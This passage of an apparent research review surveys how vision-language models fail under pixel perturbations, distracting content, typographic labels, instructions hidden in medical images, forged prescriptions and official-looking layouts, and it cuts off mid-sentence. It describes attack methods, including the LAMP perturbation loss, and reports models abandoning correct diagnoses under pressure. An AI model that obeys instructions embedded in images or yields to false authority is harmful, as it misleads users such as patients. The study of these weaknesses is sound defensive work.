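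Some models crop, enlarge or mark up the picture as they reason, which produces new visual tokens. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile*, tested such models with 12 kinds of image corruption on four question-answering datasets. The models were more accurate than ordinary VLMs on both clean and corrupted images, but their accuracy fell more steeply as the corruption increased. They traced most of this fragility to the edited patches. A crop comes from the same corrupted image, so it magnifies the damage along with the object. These corruptions were not optimised to mislead the models, but zooming in also failed to correct GPT-o3's answer about the optimised image in the M-Attack-V2 example.

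Accurate information from outside the image is more promising, but an attacker who can optimise against it may still succeed. McDonald and colleagues showed models a picture such as a soccer ball in the grass and asked for its shape. In the prompt, they included a true description of the ball, repeated up to five times, and told the model to trust the text if it conflicted with the image. They then used PGD to make the model answer "Cube", and ran similar tests for colour and texture on four images. At 16/255, five copies of the description raised the average number of steps needed to fool ordinary LLaVA only from 5.7 to 7.0. For FARE-LLaVA the number rose from 18.8 to 27.2, with wide margins of error, and the attack never succeeded against Delta2-LLaVA within 100 steps.

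Repeating a sentence is a crude substitute for reasoning, but the test shows that a true statement in the prompt may not protect a model when the attacker optimises the pixels against a prompt that includes it. At 64/255, the attack did break Delta2-LLaVA, after an average of 25 steps without the description and 63 with five copies of it. In the soccer-ball example, the perturbation succeeded by visibly reshaping the ball into something like a cube.

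## Irrelevant and overloaded content

Pixel attacks give a model false visual information, but an image can also mislead a model when everything in it is true and easy to read. For example, a geometry diagram may have an extra angle label, or a chart may appear beside another that is irrelevant to the question. Such semantic distractors cause errors when the model uses them instead of the right evidence. Overload, by contrast, occurs when the model has to process so many items that it misses the relevant one, even if none of the others looks like a plausible answer.

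### Varying relevance and quantity separately

Adding distractors to an image usually increases both the competing evidence and the total amount of content. An experiment can separate these effects by varying both the number of extra items and how easily a model could mistake them for the right evidence. If competition is the problem, one easily mistaken distractor should cause many errors, and many unrelated items should cause few. If overload is the problem, errors should increase with the number of items, whatever they show.

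In *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, Wick (2026) ran a simple version of this experiment with letters on a white background. The models had to say whether a display of 4 to 32 letters contained a red T. In the easy displays, all the other letters were black Ts, so colour alone identified the target. In the hard displays, they were red Ls and black Ts, so each shared the target's colour or shape.

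Every model was perfect on the easy displays, even with 32 letters. On hard 32-letter displays, where the other letters resembled the target, accuracy fell to 50% for GPT-4o and 54% for o4-mini, about the same as guessing. The newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 still scored 98%, or one mistake in 50 displays. A large number of letters therefore did not lower accuracy by itself.

When a red T was present, GPT-5.5 wrote about five more reasoning tokens for each extra letter in the hard displays and almost none in the easy ones. In a further test with a black T among black Ls, it used about 80 tokens to rule out a T among 4 letters and 422 among 32. In the same test, Claude Opus 4.8 used three or four tokens at every display size and made no mistakes. These are the newest models in any of the distraction experiments here, but tidy rows of letters are very different from a cluttered photograph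 or a busy web page.

In *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025) varied the number and relevance of distracting objects in photographs. They took 4,050 pictures, each of a single subject such as a dog or a vehicle, and used an image generator to add one to four objects. Some objects matched the subject (a bowl beside a dog), some suggested a different category (a birdcage beside a vehicle) and some were neutral (a television). Four open reasoning models then had to name the main object's category.

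Accuracy fell as the number of objects rose, but the size of the drop depended heavily on the kind of object. Four matching objects reduced Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's accuracy little or not at all, while four conflicting ones reduced it the most. Matching objects are an imperfect test of overload because they also provide clues to the right answer, which could offset any harm from clutter. The neutral objects provide no such clues, and they also reduced accuracy less than the conflicting ones.

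Some of the errors may come from asking for the "main object" in pictures where the answer is debatable. In one picture of a ray with a tyre added, the model described the tyre as "more prominent" and answered "vehicle". In another, an insect on a flower appeared with four items for dogs, and the model answered "dog". Bae and colleagues also found that larger distractors did more harm, so added objects may cause errors partly by dominating the picture.

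### One true but misleading detail

*Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes Distract-Bench, a benchmark released in June 2026 that tests models with a single distractor per image. The researchers collected 800 questions with images from three existing benchmarks, mostly about mathematics and diagrams. Annotators edited 100 of the images by hand, and each addition had to be meaningful, true and irrelevant to the question. For the remaining images, GPT-5.5 wrote editing instructions modelled on three similar hand-made examples, and an image generator carried them out. People then checked every result and kept 506.

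One example edit alters a puzzle about which group of cats fits a description of five kittens. It circles a wrong group and labels it "Five Cats". The label is correct, but the group doesn't fit the rest of the description. In the equation 2005 − 205 = 1300 + ?, another edit adds the note "= 200 + 5" beside the 205. Neither edit changes the correct answer or covers the evidence for it.

The main measure is again relative robustness. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 80.0% of the clean questions correctly and 73.7% of those with a distractor, so its relative robustness is 73.7 / 80.0, or 92.1%. Sun and colleagues compared it with five reasoning models that other groups had trained from it, and compared the ordinary Qwen3-VL-8B with its thinking version. They also tested two commercial models. The last two columns show how often the models' wrong and correct answers mentioned the distractor.

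| Model | Clean accuracy | With distractor | Relative robustness | Wrong answers mentioning it | Correct answers mentioning it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (base) | 80.0% | 73.7% | 92.1% | 33.8% | 13.7% |
| R1-OneVision | 71.9% | 61.3% | 85.2% | 39.3% | 16.1% |
| MM-Eureka | 81.6% | 71.9% | 88.1% | 35.2% | 16.8% |
| MMR1 | 83.4% | 75.3% | 90.3% | 44.0% | 27.3% |
| Vision-R1 | 77.1% | 66.0% | 85.6% | 32.6% | 12.0% |
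| OpenVLThinker | 82.2% | 69.4% | 84.4% | 36.8% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct (base) | 84.8% | 83.6% | 98.6% | 50.6% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 85.0% | 81.0% | 95.3% | 67.7% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4o | 76.7% | 69.2% | 90.2% | 43.8% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 78.1% | 95.6% | 53.4% | 9.1% |

All six reasoning models kept a smaller share of their clean accuracy than their base models did. The five built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept 84.4% to 90.3% of theirs.

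Sun and colleagues also applied 20 ordinary corruptions, including blur, noise, fog and compression, to the same 506 images. On average, the base models' relative robustness was 1.3 percentage points lower than that of the reasoning models under these corruptions, but 5.0 points higher with distractors. On a larger set of almost 15,000 questions, a corruption changed a correct answer into a wrong one for both a base model and its reasoning version, or for neither, 91% of the time. Sun and colleagues conclude that a reasoning model inherits its resistance to poor image quality from its base model, while its weakness to distractors is new.

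The evidence for this is reasonably good for the Qwen2.5-VL family and thin for the newer pair. The thinking version of Qwen3-VL trailed its base model by 3.3 points with distractors, but it also trailed by 2.0 points under the corruptions. Five of the six comparisons also share a single base model, so if Qwen2.5-VL-7B happened to do well on the edited images, all five gaps would look larger than they should. Lower relative robustness doesn't always mean more mistakes, since MMR1 still answered more of the questions with distractors correctly than its base model did.

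The distractors in Distract-Bench are also designed to mislead. GPT-5.5 was instructed to add a detail that would lead to a specific wrong answer, in bright red by default. People usually mark part of a diagram in red because it matters, so the benchmark tests how models respond to true but misleading details that are also emphasised. This is a harder test than the clutter in an ordinary image. Repeating it with the same details in the diagram's own style would show how much of the effect comes from the emphasis.

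### When an answer mentions the distractor

GPT-5 mentioned the distractor in 53.4% of its wrong answers but only 9.1% of its correct ones, and every other model also mentioned it more often in wrong answers. Sun and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the distractor enters the model's reasoning and leads to the wrong answer.

The counts alone don't show that the distractors caused the wrong answers that mention them. GPT-5 got about 93 of the 506 questions wrong on the clean images and 111 with distractors, a net loss of 18 answers, yet nearly 60 of its wrong answers mentioned the distractor. The distractors may have caused more than 18 errors, because some edits may also have turned wrong answers into right ones. But GPT-5 would probably have got many of those 60 questions wrong anyway. A model that is stuck on a hard question may well discuss everything in the picture, including the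 distractor.

Comparisons between models also suggest that how often a model mentions the distractor is a poor guide to how much accuracy it loses, since a model can disregard a distractor it mentions or be misled by one it doesn't. Vision-R1 and its base model each mentioned the distractor in 19.0% of their answers, but Vision-R1 lost 11.1 points of accuracy and the base model lost 6.3. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct mentioned it in 37.5% of answers and lost only 1.2 points.

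Bae and colleagues studied the same question with their photographs. They extracted the visual details mentioned in each chain of thought and calculated the share that belonged to distractors. With conflicting objects, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking was almost always wrong when that share exceeded half, and correct more than 97% of the time when it was below a fifth. Much of this correlation would appear whatever caused the errors, because a chain of thought that ends in "vehicle" will naturally describe the tyre.

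In a more direct test, they kept each finished chain of thought but stopped the final answer from attending to the words about distractors. Accuracy rose when they blocked those words and fell when they instead blocked the words about the real subject. The written details therefore do affect the answer, much as corrupted reasoning text did in the experiments that swapped chains of thought between images. The test does not show why the model wrote about the tyre. It may already have been likely to answer "vehicle" before it started writing.

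### Unrelated pictures and misleading hints

Material that doesn't point to any answer seems to do less harm. In *Is Your (Reasoning) Multimodal Language Model Vulnerable Toward Distractions?* (AAAI 2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues added distracting images and text to school science questions. The images, such as landscapes, abstract art and everyday objects, appeared either alone or beside a relevant image. The text was either the only hint or mixed into a useful one. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for one general model and three reasoning models.

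| Model | Unrelated image alone | Unrelated image beside a relevant one | Distracting hint alone | Distracting text in a useful hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −2.30 | +6.60 | −6.95 | −3.05 |
| MM-Eureka | −1.05 | +6.62 | −6.65 | −1.65 |
| VL-Rethinker | +0.30 | +6.15 | −5.75 | −1.25 |
| o4-mini | +0.60 | +1.04 | −0.40 | −1.90 |

MM-Eureka was less robust than Qwen2.5-VL-7B on Distract-Bench, but here it lost slightly less than its base model in three conditions and gained as much in the fourth. Reasoning training evidently doesn't make a model easier to distract in general. One possible reason for the difference is that a reasoning model can use an extra angle in a calculation but can't use a landscape that way.

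The gains of more than six points are strange, because an unrelated picture can't supply the answer. Something else probably changed between the two versions of the test, such as the format of the prompt. All the other models with a clean score in that condition lost between 0.3 and 4.6 points. Liu and colleagues don't explain the gains, and without an explanation that column is weak evidence about distraction.

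They also conclude that distracting text generally does more harm than distracting images. However, some of their text was false, including one example that opens with the claim that the Earth is flat. In a breakdown for VL-Rethinker, contradictory and misleading hints each lowered the score by about 3 points, irrelevant hints lowered it by 1.3, and hints with no connection to the question did not lower it. These figures don't match the model's overall drop of 5.75 points, so their order is more informative than their size. When the researchers repeated the experiment with everyday photographs, distracting images did more harm than distracting text for some models. Qwen2-VL fell from 67.2% to 62.1% with extra text and to 57.0% with an unrelated image.

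Apparent relevance also matters in other experiments with text. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) reports that text unrelated to the image generally lowered accuracy, and usually changed more answers when the prompt presented it as possibly related. In most settings, the text also biased the models against answering "yes". *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports that text-only models maintained near-perfect accuracy on simple counting problems when the distractors concerned distant subjects such as cognitive biases.

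Irrelevant text seems to lengthen a model's reasoning more than irrelevant objects in an image do. Bae and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and sorted them by length. Extra objects in the picture lowered accuracy at every length without making the reasoning longer. Extra sentences in a mathematics prompt made the reasoning longer, and the longer answers were less accurate. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) also found that accuracy fell as length increased in text tasks. Neither result shows that longer reasoning caused the errors, since a model may also write more when it is already likely to be wrong.

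### More images in the prompt

People often give a model several pages, photographs or screenshots when only one of them matters. Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Back to the Question* with 9,052 multiple-choice questions about size, counting, position and similar properties. Each question depended on one image, and they added up to five others. For most questions, they screened out any extra image that might itself have supported an answer.

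Across three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, average accuracy fell by 3.7 points with one extra image and by 13.3 points with five. When the researchers replaced each extra image with a solid black one of the same size, which removed the content but kept the number of visual tokens the same, the losses shrank to 0.9 and 3.2 points. By this measure, about three quarters of the loss from five images came from their content.

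How much of the loss came from the content of the images, and how much from the quantity of input, depended on the task. On questions about where objects were, Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 23.0 points with five real images and 2.6 with black ones. On one set of counting questions it lost 5.2 and 4.0, so most of that fairly small loss came from the quantity of input. The counting questions come from *More Images, More Problems?* (2026), which introduced a benchmark that controls the number of images and the presence of distractors separately. Huynh and colleagues note that the paper was able to improve counting by reducing the number of visual tokens, which also suggests overload.

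Black images probably understate the effect of overload, because a blank rectangle is easy to ignore. Five detailed photographs of unrelated subjects contain far more for a model to process, even if nothing in them competes with the answer, so using them as a control would give a fairer estimate.

A model may also fail because it picks the wrong image. With five distractors, Qwen2.5-VL-7B identified the relevant image in 82% to 99% of cases, depending on the benchmark. LLaVA-OneVision did so in only 26% to 34% of cases, compared with 17% for random guessing, and tended to choose the second image regardless of the relevant image's position. Telling Qwen2.5-VL-7B which image to use recovered only 2.3 of the 13.1 points it had lost. Huynh and colleagues conclude that distractors still interfere after the model has found the right image.

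That average combines opposite results. Naming the right image recovered half or more of the loss on the two benchmarks where distractors lowered accuracy most, but it reduced accuracy by about 4 points on the other three. The instruction also changed the rest of the prompt, and the new wording may itself have lowered accuracy somewhat. The claim that interference persists looks sound, but choosing the wrong image could explain more of the loss than 2.3 points suggests. Removing the other images worked much better. When the model chose an image and then answered with only that image in the prompt, it scored 76.7%, compared with 67.4% with all six images and 80.5% with the right one alone.

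*Graph-to-Vision* (2025) tested models on questions about several network diagrams, with irrelevant diagrams added as padding. The padding did consistently measurable harm only when the irrelevant diagrams outnumbered the relevant ones. Scattering the relevant diagrams among the others reduced performance further, so part of the difficulty was finding them. The number of images may also matter for safety. *Distraction is All You Need* (2025) reports that increasing the number and variety of sub-images weakened models' refusals.

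### Perturbations that spread between images

An attacker who controls only some of the images in a prompt, such as the adverts on a web page, can also perturb their pixels. In *LAMP*, Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues (2026) computed universal perturbations for this purpose, which are fixed patterns that can be added to any image. The attacker therefore does not need to know in advance which pictures or questions will accompany the perturbed image. They learned two such patterns on one open model, with a perturbation limit of 12/255, and tested them on that model and six others.

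LAMP combines five losses. Three of them make the correct words less likely and push the model's internal states and attention away from their normal values. A fourth weakens the link between an image and its number in the prompt, so that the attack works in any position. The remaining one, which the researchers call contagious, is

L = −(1/N) · Σ A(i, j)

A(i, j) is the attention from token i, in a clean image or the text, to token j, in a perturbed image. The sum covers all such pairs in every attention head of every layer, and N is the total number of heads. Lowering L makes the clean tokens take in more information from the perturbed ones.

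The attack succeeded in 75.8% of cases on average, compared with 56.3% for the best earlier attacks. Perturbing two images worked clearly better than perturbing one, but perturbing more than two added little. The attack worked best when the perturbed images came first. That makes sense for models in which each token can attend only to earlier ones, because the perturbation can then affect how the model processes every later image and the question.

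These success rates are hard to interpret without the models' clean accuracy, which the main results don't include. Ishmam and colleagues count an attack as successful when the answer is wrong, but their definition doesn't specify whether they excluded questions the model already got wrong. LAMP's success rate was 85.7% on BLINK, a difficult perception benchmark. In Huynh and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-VL-7B got about 35% of a selection of BLINK questions wrong without any attack or distractors.

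LAMP also doesn't seem to rely on overload. Against the model it was trained on, it succeeded in 73% and 68% of cases on two single-image question sets and in 70% on a multi-image set. In a comparison on that multi-image set, versions with only three of the five losses still reached 67% to 69%, while the full version reached 73%. Spreading the disturbance from image to image may help, but most of the effect looks like that of an ordinary pixel attack that transfers well.

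### Capacity, dilution or unfamiliar layouts

The simplest account of overload is attention dilution. A model's attention weights add up to a fixed total, so every extra image can take some away from the right one. If each of k distractors attracts r times as much attention as the relevant image, the relevant image's share of the attention paid to images is

share = 1 / (1 + k · r)

Adding items raises k, and making them more relevant raises r. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with one distractor, 57% to 66% of the image attention from the question's tokens went to the right image, which puts r at roughly 0.5 to 0.75. With five distractors, the formula predicts a share of 21% to 28%, and Huynh and colleagues measured 23% to 39%. The right image's share therefore fell about as much as expected from the extra images alone, or somewhat less.

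Dilution occurs, but this does not explain why irrelevant images attract so much attention or show whether the loss of attention causes the errors. To test whether it does, Huynh and colleagues stopped the text tokens from attending to the distractor images in layers 9 to 17 of the 28-layer decoder. This corrected 47% of the answers that five distractors had spoiled and spoiled only 5% of those that had stayed correct. Stopping the images from attending to one another corrected 10% and spoiled 57%. Distractors clearly do much of their harm through the question's tokens. But blocking some images also frees attention for the others, so the improvement could come from removing misleading information, undoing the dilution, or both.

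Limited capacity better explains why similar items do the most harm. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B represents objects with the same colour or shape in overlapping ways. When it searched for a particular coloured shape, its attention went mainly to distractors that shared one of those features. A model with this weakness can find a red T among many black Ts but may confuse it with the other letters when they are a mix of red Ls and black Ts. Training models to write down the coordinates of each object in turn removed such errors, which suggests that the limit is on how many similar objects a model can keep apart at once. The limit varies by model, since GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rarely failed even with 32 letters.

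Too little training on inputs with several images probably explains much of the rest. Huynh and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on other questions that came with up to eight irrelevant images. The loss from five distractors then shrank from 19.3 points to 7.9 on a score that requires the right answer for every ordering of the options. The fine-tuning added only a small set of adjustable weights, so a hard limit on capacity can't have caused most of the original loss. It may have made the multi-image layout familiar or taught the model to ignore pictures that don't fit the question, which would lower r. Training on sets of only relevant images and then testing with distractors could distinguish these explanations.

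Irrelevant content may do more harm when it is unfamiliar. When Bae and colleagues placed extra figures beside a geometry diagram in mathematics problems, unrelated tables lowered Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's accuracy more than other geometric shapes did. If competition between similar items were the cause, the shapes should have lowered it more. The researchers suggest that the tables did more harm because they were so unusual in that setting.

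## Text, labels and official-looking layouts in images

Besides distracting a model, text in an image can contain a false claim about the picture or an instruction, and the model may act on either even when it perceives everything else correctly. For example, a note reading "iPod" beside an apple is a false label, which gives the model a competing answer about what the picture shows. A note reading "say this fruit is rotten" is an instruction, and it works if the model treats text in the image like text typed by the user. A food laboratory's stamp under the words "contains pesticide" is an authority cue. The stamp is not evidence about the apple, but it may make the model more likely to accept the claim. Experiments often mix these effects, which makes it hard to tell which one caused an error.

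### From an apple to 1,162 sticky notes

Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to notice that it was learning to read. After it emerged that CLIP used written words to classify images, he suggested using words to attack it. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes these attacks, which researchers now call typographic attacks. In two examples from The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*, CLIP classified an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note as an iPod, and a dog with the word "pizza" in the picture as a pizza.

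CLIP classifies a picture by comparing its vector with the vectors of candidate captions. Captions often repeat words that appear in the picture, so training probably brings the vector for an image of the word "pizza" close to the vector for the caption "pizza". According to *QuISE* (2026), Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau related the attacks to the way the image encoder mixes written and visual concepts. *Dyslexify* (2025) locates the components responsible and suppresses them. A false label therefore partly changes CLIP's perception. But better-worded candidate captions greatly reduced the errors, which suggests that the vector still represented an apple with a note and that the narrow choice of captions hid this.

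Larger text has a stronger effect. In *Attacks on Multimodal Models*, Iablochnikov and Rogachev (2024) pasted the word "cake" onto photographs of other things. One CLIP encoder labelled 19% of them as cake at the smallest text size and 83% at the largest, where the patch covered about 60% of the picture and left little of the original object to recognise.

Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) ran a fairer test in *SCAM*. They took 1,162 photographs of objects, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as a clock beside the word "taxi". For each photograph, they made a clean version by covering the writing and another version with the same word typed digitally. Models had to choose between the object and the written word. Across 99 CLIP-type models, the handwritten word lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average. The table shows results for one CLIP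 encoder, four LLaVA models that use it, and two commercial models.

| Model | Writing covered | Handwritten word | Typed word |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP encoder used by LLaVA | 99.2% | 33.9% | 26.4% |
| LLaVA-Llama3 8B | 98.1% | 39.5% | 44.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% | 61.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% | 55.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% | 85.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 90.3% |
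| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 94.6% |

All four LLaVA models use the same visual encoder. The 34-billion-parameter model got most answers right, so the encoder must have preserved enough information about the object, and the smaller models' errors therefore arise at least partly in the decoder. Size alone may not explain the difference, since the 13-billion-parameter model did no better than the 7-billion one.

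Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that typed words are a good substitute for handwritten ones. This holds for CLIP-type models, where the typed word succeeded on 95% of the images on which the handwritten one did. For models that write answers, the overlap averaged only 62%, so results on individual images can differ even when overall accuracy is similar. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) applies the attack to household robots, using physical stickers.

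### False findings on medical images

Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Dermato-Oncology*, showed Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 close-up photographs of 52 skin lesions, half melanomas and half harmless moles. The models classified 58% to 62% of the lesions correctly. When the researchers added a small word in a corner of each image, "benign" or "malign", that always contradicted the biopsy result, accuracy fell to zero for Claude and Gemini and to 1.9% for GPT-5.4. The models also changed their answers between repeated tries on fewer than 2% of lesions, down from 15% to 25% without the word. Their stated confidence did not fall on average.

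The same word worked just as well in the file's metadata. A vision encoder doesn't process metadata, so the companies' web services probably passed the word to the models as text. If so, a false label can override a diagnosis without changing how the encoder represents the lesion.

The models' average accuracy on other questions about each lesion and patient fell only slightly, from 45.9% to 44.3%. This is only limited evidence that their perception was intact, because several of the questions, such as the one about the patient's family history, can't be answered from the image. Accuracy in estimating the lesion's size, which does require seeing it, fell from 60.5% to 53.2%.

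The models were also close to guessing before the attack, so there was little visual judgement to override. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) tested false labels against clearer evidence in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*. They used ten surgical video clips with visible bleeding, which Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-VL had all identified correctly. A false "No bleeding detected" overlay throughout the clip reduced their accuracy to 57%, 77% and 42%, respectively. On ten clips without bleeding, an overlay that falsely reported bleeding reduced Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy from 70% to 3%. Clear visual evidence seems to give some protection, though the samples are small and o4-mini's accuracy on the clips without bleeding fell from 97% to 50%.

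The researchers also asked the models to assess the blood's colour, flow, source and quantity before giving a verdict. Under attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on these steps fell from 100% to between 73% and 90%. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues conclude that the overlay disrupts the model's perception, not just its verdict. But a model already inclined towards "no bleeding" may write steps that agree with that answer, just as LLaVA's rationales rarely contradicted its wrong answers under pixel attacks.

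### Text taken as an instruction

Attacks that use instructions depend on the model following a command, rather than accepting a false label as true. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) asked four models to describe images of 18 confirmed cancers, including liver scans, endoscopy pictures and photographs of melanomas. They added an instruction to name the organ but report that it looked healthy, and placed it in the user's prompt, in the image itself or in an image shown just before it. The table gives the share of lesions each model missed, averaged over these placements, from a total of 594 attacks.

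| Model | No added instruction | Added instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Many of the instructions were hard for a person to notice. Faint or tiny text worked about as well as large, clear text on GPT-4o and Reka Core. Fainter text reduced the share of missed lesions from 69% to 14% on Claude 3 Opus and from 58% to 33% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, possibly because these models could not read some of it. Instructions in the preceding image generally did less harm.

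These models date from 2024. The experiment doesn't fully separate following an instruction from accepting a false claim. Clusmann and colleagues did not test whether a plain false statement that the organ was healthy would also make the models miss lesions. An instruction unrelated to the picture, such as a request to end the answer with a particular word, would be a cleaner test because it contains no claim for the model to accept.

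### Claimed experts and forged prescriptions

People also attribute claims to experts or support them with documents. In *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough*, Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked four open models 400 yes/no questions about medical scans. Whenever a model answered correctly, a scripted user disagreed for up to ten turns. In half of the conversations, the user also attached an image of a forged prescription with the wrong answer in its "Diagnosis" field. The models abandoned 80% of their correct answers, usually at the first objection.

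Claimed expertise had a large effect on one model. Without the prescription, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave in 46% of the time when the user only insisted, 74% when the user cited a neighbour, then a nurse and a doctor, and 91% when the user cited radiologists. For Qwen3-VL-8B the figures were 60%, 49% and 78%, so citing the neighbour, nurse and doctor was less effective than insistence alone. The scripts differed in wording as well as in claimed expertise.

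The forged prescription had opposite effects on these two models. When the user merely insisted, the prescription raised how often Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave in from 46% to 90%. When the user cited radiologists, it lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's rate from 78% to 51%. The prescription had obvious placeholder names and may have prompted Qwen3-VL-8B to re-examine the scan. When that model's first answer was wrong, the user agreed with it, but the model still switched to the right answer 70% of the time with the prescription and 47% without it.

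Models sometimes rejected a document in words but later changed their answers anyway. Qwen2.5-VL-7B rejected the prescription as evidence in 385 conversations while its answer was still correct, but later switched to a wrong answer in 77% of them. Qwen3-VL-8B switched in only 11% of 513 such conversations. The effect of the prescription's appearance is uncertain because the user's messages also mentioned the prescription, and that text alone might have caused the same changes.

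MedGemma, the only medical model in the study, gave in at least 97% of the time in every condition. *Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used a separate benchmark of 5,000 questions and also found that medical fine-tuning made models more likely to yield to authority and emotional appeals, with failure rates of up to 75%.

To isolate the effect of the source, Bhowal and Mahanta (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, changed one clinical detail in a model's own reasoning and presented the same altered text as evidence from different sources. MedGemma changed its answer 46.1% of the time when the text was attributed to a senior radiologist, 42.5% when it was attributed to a medical student, and 46.9% when it was labeled only "Evidence". Attribution to the student therefore made the model less likely to change its answer than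 the bare label did, while attribution to the radiologist did not make it more likely. LLaVA-Med followed the radiologist and the student about equally often (26.8% and 25.3%) and the unattributed evidence more often (38.0%).

Models also defer to sources when there is no image. *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) tested 11 models on text alone and found that wrong endorsements misled them more as the endorser's claimed expertise rose. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) added a note in which a "verified source" endorsed a wrong answer. In seven of eight models, the note reversed 45% to 88% of correct answers. Kumar and Chopra could also suppress deference to sources inside a model without equally suppressing agreement with the user, and vice versa. Ahmed and colleagues' scripts combine the two, because the insistent user also cites the radiologist.

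### Does an official look make a claim more credible?

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dressed in Authority*, propose that VLMs learn a "visual trust bias" towards logos, journal layouts and official forms from the many such documents in their training data. They found that LLaVA attended disproportionately to logos, column layouts and headers when generating the first words of an answer, whatever the prompt. On a harmfulness scale of 1 (lowest) to 5, GPT-4.1 rated most harmful inputs in official layouts 1, but rated most inputs with the same aims from an earlier attack 3 to 5. They also report that official layouts made models less likely to refuse harmful requests.

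Neither measurement shows that models trust official-looking layouts. A header is large, high in contrast and useful for identifying the type of document, so a model might attend to it just as much if it distrusted the source. The harmfulness ratings compare official layouts with a different kind of attack image, so the difference may come from other features of those images. The right comparison would be between an official layout and a plain page with the same words and picture, but putting a claim into an official layout often changes its wording and legibility too.

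*GradeTrap* (Dessai, 2026) comes much closer to a controlled test. Dessai wrote 60 questions about practical trade-offs, each with two defensible answers, and first established which answer each model preferred. The models then saw an image in which a student had given the preferred answer and a card below showed the other one. Only the card's heading varied. The prompt told the models to solve the question independently and ignore all annotations. The table shows how often they chose the answer on the card, for the 45 questions on which all three models had a stable preference.

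| Heading on the card | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Haiku 4.5 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative answer | 4.4% | 3.7% | 8.1% | 5.4% |
| Peer review | 2.2% | 5.2% | 14.1% | 7.2% |
| Teacher review | 16.3% | 5.2% | 15.6% | 12.3% |
| Official answer key | 31.1% | 8.9% | 34.8% | 24.9% |

Compared with the label "Alternative answer", the official key label raised the rate by 19.5 points (95% interval 13.6 to 25.7), and the teacher's review label raised it by 6.9 points. The effect of the peer review label was too small to distinguish from zero. The claim, its position and its styling stayed the same, so legibility can't explain the result.

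However, the test concerns the words in a heading, not the look of a document. An answer key also differs from other kinds of authority because it shows which answer will be marked correct, so models may make some of the switches to give the expected answer. Both answers are defensible, so switching isn't necessarily a mistake. Dessai saw Gemini models choose wrong answers under similar cues on questions with an objectively correct answer, but did not measure how often.

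The only direct comparison of styles gives little support to the authority explanation. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues also displayed the false "no bleeding" message in the style of the device information on a surgical screen. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 93% of the time with the device-style message and 77% with the plain overlay. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the figures were 90% and 57%. The two versions were equally harmful to o4-mini, which was right 50% of the time with each. But the device-style message was less conspicuous, which could have hidden any advantage from looking official.

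### A two-by-two test

A better experiment would test every combination of layout (official or plain) and claim (true or false), using the same words, letter size and position throughout. The model should sometimes get the questions wrong from the picture alone, so that a true claim can improve accuracy. The table gives the expected change in accuracy when the layout goes from plain to official.

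| Possible effect of the official layout | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| The claim seems more credible | Rises | Falls |
| The claim is easier to read | Rises | Falls |
| The layout distracts from the picture | Falls | Falls |
| The layout prompts closer checking of the picture | Rises or stays the same | Rises |

An experiment that uses only false claims can't distinguish between the effects of credibility, legibility and distraction. Adding true claims would separate distraction from the other two. To rule out legibility, the experimenter could ask the model to copy out the claim and keep only the images where it succeeds with both layouts. A third layout that is equally elaborate but has no authority, such as a party invitation, would show whether any busy design has the same effect.

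*MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) shows why the true claims matter for comparison. Ten models were given chest X-rays and asked to choose among 12 findings, then asked again with true or misleading context. Among cases that a model had got right from the image alone, it made errors 62% of the time when an arrow pointed to the wrong place and 42% of the time when the arrow pointed to the real abnormality. The second figure suggests that the false annotation does not explain the whole 62%. The samples were small, and some of the original answers were probably lucky guesses that any change might have disturbed.

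With text, the truth of the claim mattered much more. A misleading preliminary note caused errors in 78% of cases, and an accurate one in 13%. Misleading reports on an earlier X-ray caused errors in 61% of cases, fewer than the misleading notes, although a finished report sounds more authoritative than a preliminary note. The note described the current image, so its relevance may have mattered more than the report's formality. Lee and colleagues point out that they did not vary authority and formality separately.

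None of these studies fills all four cells:

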